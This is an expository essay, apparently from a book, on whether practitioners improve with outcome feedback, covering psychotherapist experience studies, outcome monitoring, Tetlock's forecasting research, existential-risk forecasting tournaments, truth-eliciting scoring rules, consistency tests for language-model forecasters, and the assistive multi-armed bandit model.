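*Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) followed the same therapists over time. Most older studies of experience compared veterans with novices at a single point, and the two groups may differ in many other ways. The data came from 18 years of records at a large American university's counselling centre. They covered 6,591 patients, all of whom had started with OQ-45 scores in the clinical range and attended at least three sessions. The 170 therapists had 4.73 years of data on average, although half had less than 2.6 years. The centre assigned patients mainly by which therapist had a free slot, so experienced therapists should not have received systematically harder cases.

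For each patient, the researchers subtracted the last OQ-45 score from the first and divided the result by the standard deviation of the scores. The average improvement was 17 points, or 0.94 standard deviations, which is similar to the results of clinical trials. They then fitted a multilevel model, which treats patients as grouped under therapists:

Y = γ₀ + γ₁t + u₀ + u₁t + e

Y is a patient's improvement, and t is the number of years since the therapist's first patient in the records. The first two terms describe the average therapist, whose patients improve by γ₀ at the start, an amount that changes by γ₁ each year. The next two describe how a particular therapist differs from that average at the start (u₀) and in the yearly change (u₁). The remainder, e, is specific to the individual patient. If therapists get better with experience, γ₁ should be positive.

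The effect size for each year of experience was −0.012, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.021 to −0.004. That is a loss of about a fifth of a point a year on the 180-point scale. After ten years it would amount to about two points, while a reliable change is 14. Goldberg and colleagues translate it into one fewer successful outcome per year for every 148 patients. Measuring experience by previous patients instead of years also showed a tiny decline. The result held after adjusting for patients' initial distress and length of treatment, and for the therapist's caseload, age and earlier training. It also held when therapists with less than a year of data were excluded.

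The average therapist in this clinic got slightly worse, but the decline is too small to matter much to any patient. When the researchers fitted a separate line to each therapist's results, 67 of the 170 lines, or 39%, sloped upwards. These lines are too noisy to show that 39% of therapists were learning, because half of the therapists had 19 patients or fewer, and some lines show implausible changes of four or five standard deviations a year. The multilevel model allows for this noise. If therapists' yearly changes follow a bell curve, the model's estimate of how much they vary implies that only about a quarter of therapists were improving.

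Patients did become less likely to leave after one or two sessions as their therapists gained experience, with the odds falling by about 2% per year. Therapists may have learned this from the feedback available to them. A therapist finds out within a week or two that a new patient hasn't come back, but may never find out that a regular patient would have done better with someone else. The effect was small, though, and no longer statistically significant when the researchers measured experience by number of patients rather than years.

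Goldberg and colleagues cite a survey of more than 4,000 therapists in several countries, most of whom said they had developed professionally over their careers. Those with at least 15 years of practice were more likely than less experienced therapists to feel that their work was effective. These impressions are poor evidence of improvement, since the therapists at the American university clinic might well have reported them too. The surveyed therapists may still have been right, because many of them worked in other settings and had much longer careers than those at the clinic.

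Therapists at the clinic could see their patients' scores throughout and use them as they saw fit, so these results do not show what happens to therapists who work without feedback. The clinic's therapists were better informed than nearly all the doctors in the studies of medical experience, and still did not improve on average. They were not required to act on the scores, however, and there is no record of how many looked at them. The scores also ended with the patient's last session, so neither the therapists nor the researchers learned how patients were doing a year later.

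In Germany, Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with 241 therapists and 3,432 patients at a university outpatient clinic. *Does Practice Really Make Perfect?* found largely no link between experience and its measures, including early termination, so neither the decline nor the improvement in keeping patients reappeared. It did find some preliminary evidence that experienced therapists needed fewer sessions to achieve the same result. If this holds up, patients would benefit in a way that before-and-after scores cannot show.

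Much longer careers may not help either. *Practice-Based Evidence* analyses 45 years of results from one private practice and also finds that the therapist's effectiveness did not improve. Unusually, this therapist rated outcomes less favourably than the patients did. The therapist may have been modest or the patients grateful, but the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

A recent study of trainees seems more encouraging. In *Therapist Trainee Experience and Client Outcome* (2026), Saadet Zumbul and Dennis Kivlighan analysed 16 years of data from an American university's counselling service, where 45 doctoral trainees treated 192 clients. The psychologist Daryl Chow describes the study in detail on his blog. The trainees practised psychodynamic therapy, which explores how past relationships and unconscious feelings shape present problems. Treatment was long, averaging about 60 sessions,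 and clients filled in the OQ-45 at every eighth session. Zumbul and Kivlighan measured experience by the hours each trainee had spent with clients under supervision, rather than by years.

More hours went with lower distress (an effect of 0.31 standard deviations), and the link was stronger for clients who started out more distressed. Zumbul and Kivlighan had also expected a stronger link for clients whom a trainee saw later, but they didn't find one. Chow concludes that the trainees got better at helping their current client but didn't carry the skill over to the next one.

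A trainee's hours accumulate while the same client's therapy goes on, so it is difficult to tell whether the trainee is learning or the client is recovering. The effect did not carry over to later clients, which is what one would expect if much of it were ordinary recovery. Chow suspects that the training mattered more than the hours, since supervisors met each trainee every week and reviewed recordings of sessions. The study had no group of trainees with less supervision, so it cannot show whether that is right.

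### When feedback helps the client

Many clinics now track clients' scores throughout therapy, a practice called *routine outcome monitoring*, and often warn the therapist when a client is not progressing as expected. Lambert and colleagues ran the first trials of these warnings. Therapists typically received feedback on some of their clients but not on others, and most of the trials assigned clients to the two groups at random. Because the same therapists treated both groups, differences in their skill could not explain the results.

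Feedback made little difference for clients who were making steady progress, but it helped those who had gone off track. According to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, off-track clients made up between about 18% and more than 40% of the total, depending on the clinic. The benefits were largest when therapists also received a *clinical support tool*. This starts with a second questionnaire about off-track clients' relationship with the therapist, motivation, support from friends and family, and recent life events. It then offers the therapist ways to address any problems found. Lambert reports that with feedback and the tool together, the share of off-track clients who deteriorated fell from 20.1% to 5.5%, and the share with a good outcome rose from 22.3% to 55.5%.

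In one of Lambert's examples, a student who was about to get married kept asking her therapist, an older man, for his opinion of wedding dresses. He thought she was avoiding her fears about marriage. Then the software flagged her as off track, and a second questionnaire showed that she had little support. He realized that her parents disapproved of her fiancé, and that whenever she asked her mother for advice about the wedding, her mother tried to make her doubt her choice. He suggested a session with the parents. The questionnaire gave him a reason to doubt his first explanation, though it didn't explain why she kept asking about dresses.

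Later research has found smaller effects. In the trials Lambert lists, feedback with the support tool improved off-track clients' scores by 0.70 to 0.75 standard deviations at college counselling centres, but by only 0.12 to 0.54 in other settings, such as clinics for eating disorders or substance abuse. The largest meta-analysis, *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration* by de Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021), combined 58 studies with 21,699 patients and found an overall effect of 0.15 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen client with feedback would have a better result than a randomly chosen client without it about 54% of the time.

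| Evidence | Clients | Effect of feedback, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert's list, college counselling centres, with support tool | Off track | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Lambert's list, other settings, with support tool | Off track | 0.12 to 0.54 |
| de Jong and colleagues | All | 0.15 |
| de Jong and colleagues | Off track | 0.17 |

The last two rows raise doubts about the early finding that feedback helps mainly off-track clients, because across all the studies off-track clients benefited hardly more than the rest. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* compares eleven meta-analyses and finds effects of 0.35 to 0.49 for off-track clients whose therapists had a support tool. So helping therapists find out what is wrong may matter more than letting them know that something is. But the studies with and without support tools also differed in other ways, and Lambert's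 group, which developed the tools, ran several of the most favourable trials.

Many trials also measure success with the same questionnaire that supplied the feedback. Clients who know that the therapist will read their answers might understate their distress to avoid an awkward conversation, and therapists might concentrate on whatever the questionnaire asks about. Either would improve the scores more than it improved the client's life. Feedback also made clients somewhat less likely to drop out, which is reassuring because dropout does not depend on how they fill in a form.

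Feedback seems to help weaker therapists more than strong ones. *Progress feedback narrows the gap between more and less effective therapists* combined six trials with 131 therapists and 4,549 participants, all using the OQ-45, and found that when feedback was available, clients' results depended less on which therapist they had. This would happen if good therapists already noticed most of the problems that feedback warns them about.

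### Turning feedback into skill

Trials like Lambert's show whether feedback helps the current client, but they are badly suited to showing whether it makes someone a better therapist. Therapists who learned a general lesson from their clients with feedback would also apply it to their clients without feedback, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

Better evidence comes from a mental health agency that set out to improve its therapists. Goldberg, Rousmaniere and Bruce Wampold describe it alongside their university study in an article for the Society of Clinical Psychology. Both organizations tracked clients' scores, but the agency reviewed them routinely in supervision. Every two weeks, staff and trainees could also meet an outside consultant to discuss clients who were not progressing. They chose specific skills to work on, such as strengthening the relationship with a client.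 Over time the agency's results improved by a small but statistically significant amount. Individual therapists improved too, so the gain did not come only from hiring better ones.

The agency had no comparison group, and its staff knew that management wanted better scores. Still, the contrast with the university clinic suggests that therapists learn from outcome data only if they do something with it.

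The agency's therapists used a form of *deliberate practice*, which means working on a particular weakness, at a level just beyond one's current ability, with immediate feedback and many repetitions. A therapist and a colleague might rehearse a difficult conversation until it goes well. Chow and colleagues (2015) found that therapists who spent more time trying to improve their skills had better results, while years of experience made no significant difference. But that analysis covered only 17 therapists, and good therapists may enjoy practising more. When Janse and colleagues repeated the study in 2022, the time therapists said they spent on learning did not predict their clients' outcomes, according to the replication database FORRT. Both studies are a weak test of deliberate practice, since an hour of reading or listening to a lecture can count as learning without involving any feedback.

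Therapists who want to improve will also struggle to find out which training works. According to an article in the Psychotherapy Bulletin, almost all studies of training for licensed therapists measure its results by the therapists' satisfaction. Satisfaction was high, as one might expect when people have just spent time and money on a course. Like a therapist with a polite client, the trainers therefore know little about whether they helped.

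### Whether psychotherapy has experts

In *Expertise in Psychotherapy: An Elusive Goal?* (2014), Terence Tracey, Wampold and two colleagues concluded that there is little sign of expertise in psychotherapy. Therapists generally do not get better with experience, and Tracey and colleagues thought a major reason was that therapists lack good information about the results of their work. The argument resembles Kahneman and Klein's. Chess players and astronomers improve because their decisions have clear and predictable consequences, while a therapist who challenges a client may never know whether that was what helped.

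In the university study, published two years later, therapists had much of the information that Tracey and colleagues thought was missing, so a lack of that information cannot be the whole explanation. The agency's results fit better with a revised explanation, in which therapists need both the information and regular occasions to work out what to do differently.

Critics have questioned whether outcomes are the right test. In a reply published the same year, Shanteau and Weiss distinguished the expertise of individuals from that of a whole field. Goldberg and colleagues cite them as arguing that researchers should instead examine particular skills, such as how well a therapist carries out a technique. A client's recovery also depends on money, family and luck, so a skilled therapist can have poor results. But Goldberg and colleagues point out that researchers have struggled to show that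 clients do better with therapists whom observers rate as more competent.

Hill and colleagues (2017) propose a broader set of criteria for expertise, which includes clients' outcomes as well as experience, personal and relational qualities, credentials, reputation and self-assessment. These may describe what therapists mean when they call a colleague an expert, but most of them are much less useful to a client choosing a therapist. Experience did not predict better results in the two large studies that followed therapists over time, and nearly all therapists rate themselves near the top.

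Some therapists get better results than others. According to the article by Goldberg, Rousmaniere and Wampold, the choice of therapist typically explains about 5% of the variation in clients' outcomes, though it explained only about 1% in their own university study. One could reasonably call the best therapists experts, even if experience did not make them so. But without measured outcomes, neither therapists nor clients could reliably tell who the best ones are.

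Tracey has since recommended that therapists look for evidence against their own ideas. In an interview on the podcast Psychotherapy and Applied Psychology, he discusses treating a view of a client as a hypothesis to disprove, and the value of professional self-doubt. The therapist who interpreted questions about wedding dresses as avoidance could have written down what he would expect to hear if he was wrong, then asked his client about her parents.

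## Forecasters whose questions resolve late or never

A therapist who writes down what they expect from a client and later checks is making a forecast. Weather forecasters do this every day and usually learn by the next day whether they were right. People who forecast elections and wars may wait years, and often word their predictions so loosely that no result could contradict them. People who estimate the chance that humanity will survive the century are unlikely to learn whether their estimates were any good.

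The US National Weather Service has issued probabilities of rain to the public nationwide since 1965. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from working forecasts and experiments that forecasters could state reliable probabilities, both for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. Meteorologists use "reliable" to mean calibrated.

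Weather forecasters have unusually good conditions for learning. They find out within a day whether they were right, whatever anyone does about the forecast, and their predictions don't affect the weather. Doctors who X-ray only some of their patients don't find out many of the outcomes, and the typhoid doctor caused the outcomes he predicted.

Even so, *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found that National Weather Service rain forecasts, though relatively well calibrated, were somewhat lacking in discrimination, the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. Daily feedback is better suited to fixing calibration than discrimination. A forecaster who notices that it rained on only half of the "70%" days can start saying 50% on days like those. Improving discrimination takes more knowledge of the atmosphere, which a tally of past forecasts does not supply.

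### Experts who could explain any result

In 1984 the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking political experts for forecasts that he could score. *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* (University of Pennsylvania), Tetlock's own account of the project, counts 284 experts and 28,000 predictions by its end in 2003. The experts included officials, professors and journalists, with views ranging from Marxist to libertarian.

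In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes how experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes. For example, they forecast whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Tetlock scored them on calibration and discrimination, and they were often only slightly more accurate than chance.

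Unlike a therapist whose client stops coming, these experts could read about the outcomes in a newspaper. Outside the study, though, they had rarely made claims that the news could prove wrong. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), which draws on Tetlock's work, points out that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on the context. Experts also say that something will follow "all else equal", a condition that never holds.

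When a forecast failed, the experts could defend the theory behind it by saying that the event almost happened or that it would still happen eventually. A summary of Tetlock's book by the investment site CXO Advisory adds a third defence, bad luck. For example, an expert who had predicted the fall of a government could say that it survived by one vote, that it would fall within two years, or that nobody could have foreseen the earthquake that united the country behind it.

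Any of these excuses may be true. An event with a 20% probability still happens one time in five, so a single surprise refutes very little. But an expert who has said "80%" a hundred times and been right fifty times has to blame bad luck for about thirty more misses than the forecasts implied. Without a written record, the expert can keep excusing each miss separately.

The audience doesn't correct the problem either. According to CXO Advisory's summary, Tetlock found that the best forecasters tended to draw on many ideas and hedge their predictions, while the media preferred more decisive and flamboyant experts. An invitation to appear on television, like a thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer, comes before anyone knows whether the expert or the chatbot was right.

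### Practice that somebody scores

Tetlock later co-led the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The team did far better than IARPA had thought possible. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock credited selecting good forecasters, letting them interact, training them, and combining their forecasts with an "extremizing" algorithm. Training and interaction can make a person better at forecasting. Selection only identifies people who are already good, and extremizing improves the combined forecast without improving anyone's judgement.

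Extremizing pushes an average forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Suppose three people each give a government a 50% chance of falling, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds of a fall by 7/3, so someone who had all three would put the odds at (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. The average of 70% is therefore too low. But if all three had read the same newspaper article, 70% would be right and 93% would be far too high. An organizer with hundreds of resolved questions can learn how far to extremize. Without outcomes, the organizer may not be able to tell whether the forecasters had separate evidence or read the same article.

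Selecting good forecasters also requires outcomes. The tournament used results to identify its most accurate participants, whom the project named *superforecasters*. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 questions to tell a consistently accurate forecaster from a lucky one. The Good Judgment Project built up such records in nine months because its questions resolved quickly. Someone who made one ten-year forecast a month would need more than eight years to make a hundred, and would learn the last result about eighteen years after starting.

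### Forecasts for the end of the century

Tournaments of this kind work poorly for long-range risks. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which Tetlock co-wrote, attributes this to slow feedback on accuracy and the difficulty of finding early indicators of the distant outcome. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was an attempt to see what could be done despite these problems. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The organizers paid for persuasive arguments as well as good forecasts.

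The specialists' and superforecasters' estimates started far apart and remained so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most, in percentage points, about AI.

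Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, note that four months of argument should have changed the minds of people who were weighing the evidence impartially. They suspect that participants looked for confirmation of what they already thought, and did so more freely when the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the next few years. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

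Part of the explanation may be more mundane. One participant recalled, in the comments on the institute's announcement, that replies often took more than a week, by which time the original reasoning had faded from memory. But there are other signs that estimates of extinction risk are easily swayed when they can't be checked against outcomes. A reader pointed out that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in so many") than when they answered in percentages. The two versions of the question may have come with different examples, and specialists probably have firmer views than the public. Still, a weather forecaster whose estimates depended that much on the format would discover the problem within a week by comparing them with the weather.

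Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions, including four about AI. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY test language models on mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, respectively. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
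|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are weak evidence that the specialists should also be trusted on extinction, because all four depend on how fast AI improved and so are closer to one surprise than to four. Both groups also overestimated progress in green technology, the specialists by more. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among specialists. Specialists seem to have expected faster change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on carbon capture.

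The groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks. So a good record on questions that resolve within three years does little to help decide whom to believe about 2100.

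### Scoring forecasters against each other

When the outcome is not available, an organizer can compare forecasters with one another. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and paying each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other group to be careful and well informed should predict its median by working out the best answer. The method also applies to events that never happen, such as the effects of a resignation letter that nobody sent.

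The obvious danger is that people agree on a wrong answer. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They could say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize if and only if all three give the same number. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they have to do it too to win, provided that everyone who does it reaches the same answer. But if their models share a flaw and the true figure is two billion, all three still win the prize.

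The method can also penalize forecasters for knowing more. A forecaster who has read an important article in a language few others read will score better by ignoring it, since the other group won't have taken it into account. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. That figure depends on the chances being independent. If nobody on that team reads the language, all 50 will miss the article.

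The researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. One group could win a bonus for accuracy and another for coming close to a panel of superforecasters. A control group knew its bonuses would go to people drawn at random. On a standardized scale of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for those rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the panel and −0.34 for the control group. When they scored the whole range of values people thought possible, instead of the middle estimate, rewarding accuracy worked slightly better than rewarding agreement with the panel.

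Nobody in this experiment saw a result before finishing, so the rewarded groups cannot have learned from feedback. They probably tried harder, since their median times on the survey were 41 to 44 minutes, compared with 37 for the control group. The prospect of a score can therefore improve forecasts even when forecasters receive their scores too late to learn from them.

The panel was a good target because its members had proven records on short-term questions and were competing for accuracy. Superforecasters would have been a poor target on questions about AI. Suppose one of them had privately thought there was a 30% chance of gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Answering about 2%, to match the others, would have earned that person a better reciprocal score than answering 30%, even though it was a worse forecast.

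This makes another of the tournament's results hard to interpret. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates of every risk. They may be better judges in general, or they may only have a better understanding of what most forecasters believe, which would be useful in a tournament but is little evidence about the risks.

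### Rewarding honest answers

Other methods aim at honesty. A therapist's client may say that the sessions are helping out of politeness, and the therapist cannot look inside the client's head to check. The economist and psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward truthful answers to such questions in 2004, under the name *Bayesian truth serum*. Everyone answers a multiple-choice question and also estimates what share of people will choose each answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for an answer as

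score = log(actual share / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

An answer earns a positive score if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 100 people who left their jobs say whether they are glad they did.

1. Forty say yes, and each of them predicts that 50% will say yes. Sixty say no, and each predicts that 20% will say yes.
2. The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 0.5^0.4 × 0.2^0.6, or about 0.29. For "no" it is 0.5^0.4 × 0.8^0.6, or about 0.66.
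3. With natural logarithms, "yes" scores log(0.40/0.29), or about 0.33, and "no" scores log(0.60/0.66), or about −0.10.

The people who said no get a negative score, but they still had good reason to be honest. People tend to treat their own feelings as evidence of what others feel. Someone who regrets leaving expects 80% to say no and realizes that happier people will guess lower, so they expect "no" to be more common than the average prediction. Someone who is glad they left reasons the same way about "yes". Both expect the honest answer to score best, although only one of the two answers can be more common than predicted.

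The proof assumes that people reason like ideal statisticians from the same starting beliefs, and Weaver and Prelec doubt that real respondents do. So they tested the truth serum by asking people which items they recognized on lists of names and terms, a third of them invented. Participants who could earn money through the truth serum claimed to recognize fewer of the invented items than a control group did, even when they also got ten cents for every item they said they knew.

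The method rewards honest, considered answers, which can still be wrong. If many people sincerely think they have heard of an invented name because it resembles a real one, their answer can earn a high score. Levitt's volunteers may have been equally sincere about whether they had decided correctly, but their answers barely predicted their later happiness.

A later version is also meant to find the correct answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and also expected most people to get it wrong. "No" was therefore more popular than people had predicted, and the method picks the answer whose popularity most exceeds the prediction. Across 490 questions,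 including dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions and estimates of artwork prices, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote.

The "surprisingly popular" method correctly answers whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania because some people know that the capital is Harrisburg. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong. On a question about the year 2100, there may be no informed minority for the method to find.

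### Checking whether forecasts fit together

If a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same election, we can tell before the election that at least one of the forecasts is wrong. Suppose someone bets against both parties at those odds by selling the forecaster two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrats win and the other paying $1 if the Republicans win. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so they make at least 20 cents whatever the result. A set of bets that profits whatever happens is called a *Dutch book*, and the guaranteed profit measures how badly the forecasts contradict each other.

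In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested language models on ten logical rules. One is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini broke this rule in 58% of the pairs based on questions from forecasting sites, counting only violations at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. More consistent models also tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for rules about conditional probabilities, where it reached up to 0.92. For the rule about opposites, it was positive on one set of questions and negative on another.

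Consistency and accuracy may be correlated only because better models are better at both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the targeted rules but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster can also pass several of the consistency tests by answering 50% to every question.

Among newer models, consistency varies much more than accuracy does. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked fifteen models about the next day's returns on shares. One model gave a 40% chance to a small fall, 38% to a small rise and 82% to one or the other, which should have been 78%. Such inconsistencies would have guaranteed a bettor a profit averaging about 0.2 cents per dollar staked against the most consistent model and 20 cents against the least. The models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216,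 though the more consistent models again tended to be more accurate.

The contradictions got worse in the model that Andrews and Sarkar studied most closely when it was given irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70% or that the user felt really optimistic. People who ask a chatbot about their own lives are likely to add similar remarks. The contradictions almost disappeared when the researchers asked all fourteen questions about a share at once, so the model could make its forecasts agree when it answered the questions together.

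They also asked about returns two, five and ten years ahead. The certain profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar, and they could calculate it without waiting for the actual returns. But the test measures only whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with one another, and consistent answers can all share the same mistake. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance would also have passed if they gave 97.7% to the alternative.

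Training on real outcomes seems to improve consistency as a side effect. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a language model for accurate forecasts of events that had already resolved. The model also contradicted itself less on Paleka and colleagues' tests. Paleka and colleagues had tried to make forecasts more accurate by making them consistent, but this didn't reliably work. For questions about 2100, only their method can be tried today, because there are no outcomes to train on yet.

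## A robot that sees a person's choices but never the rewards

Nobody has yet seen the outcomes of forecasts about 2100. In everyday life, somebody usually sees the outcome, but the assistant may not. For example, if a robot rearranges a woman's desk, she knows by the evening whether she had a comfortable day, but the robot learns only what she asks for the next morning.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, turned this situation into a mathematical model. A *multi-armed bandit* is a standard problem in statistics, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and has to divide the plays between finding out which machine is best and using the one that looks best so far. In the assistive version there are two players, and each round has three steps:

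1. The person suggests an option, based on which options the two have used so far and what rewards followed.
2. The robot sees the suggestion and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees what the robot picked and receives the reward. The robot does not see the reward.

Unlike in an assistance game, the person is still finding out what she wants.

The two players share one score, their *regret*, which is the reward they lose by comparison with always using the best option:

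regret = Σ (μ* − μₖ) × nₖ

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option, μₖ is the average reward of option k, and nₖ is the number of times the robot has picked it. If the best desk arrangement is comfortable on 80% of days and another is comfortable on 40%, each day spent in the second adds 0.4 to the regret.

### How the robot can help without seeing a reward

Suppose first that the woman already knows which arrangement suits her, but carelessly asks for the other one 30% of the time. A robot that always picks her most frequent suggestion will soon settle on the right one. Chan and colleagues prove that its expected regret never exceeds a fixed limit, however long they continue. With two options, the limit is the difference in average reward divided by (√0.7 − √0.3)², which is about 4.8 comfortable days here. Without the robot, she would lose that many to carelessness in forty days.

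A person who is still learning may have one bad day with the best arrangement and never ask for it again. Copying her does not fix this, but the robot can make sure she tries everything. On certain days it ignores her suggestion and tries each arrangement in turn, and on all other days it picks the one she has suggested most often. These trials become rarer over time but never stop. If they fell on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on through the square numbers, they would take up 1% of the first 10,000 days and 0.1% of the first million.

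The trials eventually give the woman plenty of experience with every arrangement, so her averages approach the true ones. As long as she suggests the arrangement with the best average more often than any other, her most frequent suggestion will eventually be the best arrangement. The share of days spent in worse ones then falls towards zero. Her actual comfort improves, even though the robot never learns how comfortable any arrangement is.

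To help her this way, the robot has to overrule her. On trial days it gives her arrangements she did not ask for, including some she has good reason to dislike. On other days it may ignore what she wants that morning and go by what she has usually wanted. The proof also sets no limit on how long she will have to wait for the help, and a real person might send the robot away after a week.

### A poor learner who is easy to help

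The robot can do much better if the person's suggestions reveal more. In a simple strategy called *win-stay-lose-shift*, the person asks for the same option again after a good result and for a different one, chosen at random, after a bad result. Someone who follows it on her own never settles on one option. If one arrangement gives a good day 80% of the time and the other 40%, she would leave the better one after a fifth of her days there and the worse one after three-fifths, so she would spend a quarter of her days in the worse arrangement, however long she continued.

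A robot that knows her strategy, though, can tell from each suggestion exactly how the day before went. The table shows what the two do over a few days with three arrangements, A, B and C.

| Day | She suggests | The robot infers that the day before was | The robot picks | How the day goes, which only she sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | | A | Good |
| 2 | A | Good | B | Bad |
| 3 | C | Bad | C | Good |
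| 4 | C | Good | B | Good |
| 5 | B | Good | | |

By the morning of day 5, the robot knows that A and C were each good on the one day they were tried, and that B was good on one day out of two. The woman has the same record, so the robot can use any method that works for an ordinary bandit, including the best one. An obedient robot would now pick B, which has the worst record so far. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a person using this strategy with a robot's help had an average regret of 3.5 over 50 rounds, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner.

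The strategy does not even need to make sense as a way of choosing. A person who asked for A after every good day and for B after every bad one, whatever the robot had picked, would be just as easy to help. What counts is how much her suggestions reveal, and Chan and colleagues prove a minimum:

I ≥ (1 − f) × log₂ N − 1

N is the number of options, f is the highest acceptable chance that the robot picks a wrong one, and I is the information, in bits, that her suggestions so far give about which option is best. One bit is enough to halve the possibilities. With 1,024 options, a robot that may be wrong at most 10% of the time needs at least 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 bits. The formula gives a very low minimum when there are only a few options, so it is mainly useful as a warning about choices among many.

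Her suggestions cannot contain more information about the best option than her experience does, so the robot must also let her experience enough options. If her suggestions do not depend on her experience, no robot can learn from them. For example, a therapy client who politely says after every session that it helped gives the therapist no information about whether it did.

In simulations with twelve strategies, those whose first five choices carried more information about the best option tended to have lower regret with a robot's help (a correlation of −0.82). Less random strategies were generally easier to assist, because the robot can't tell a random choice from a meaningful one.

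### How copying locks both players in

Without the trials, the robot picks the woman's most frequent suggestion. This works well when she knows what she wants, but it can fail permanently when she is still learning and always asks for whatever looks best so far.

Suppose she knows that her old arrangement is good on half of all days, but doesn't know that a new one would be good on 80% of days. She asks for the new one, hoping it is better, and the robot provides it. If the first day is bad, which has a 20% chance of happening, her average for the new arrangement is zero, so she asks for the old one. The robot provides that if it settles ties by following her latest suggestion. Nothing that happens in the old arrangement can change her opinion of the new one, so she asks for the old one every day. As the robot counts these suggestions, it becomes ever more certain that the old arrangement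 is what suits her. She loses an average of 0.3 good days per day for the rest of her life.

In this example the robot only fails to help her, since she would have got stuck alone too. It does harm when the person would have experimented. Someone who tries a random arrangement now and then will eventually find a better one, unless a robot treats each experiment as a slip and replaces it with her usual choice. Such a robot helps produce the one-sided evidence that seems to prove it right, like the doctor who X-rayed only feverish patients.

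### What the simulations found

Chan and colleagues measured how much this matters in a task with four options and 50 rounds. Each option gave a reward of 1 or 0, and its chance of giving 1 was drawn at random between 0% and 100%. A neural network served as the robot. The training software used the rewards to improve the network, but the network received only the person's suggestions and its own past picks.

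The researchers trained one network for each of five learning strategies, and a sixth for a person who knows the best option and asks for it, apart from occasional mistakes. The table shows how much the robot raised or lowered the reward over the 50 rounds.

| How the person actually chooses | Robot with the right model | Robot that assumes she already knows what is best |
|---|---|---|
| Usually asks for the best average so far, otherwise at random | +2.13 | −3.95 |
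| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
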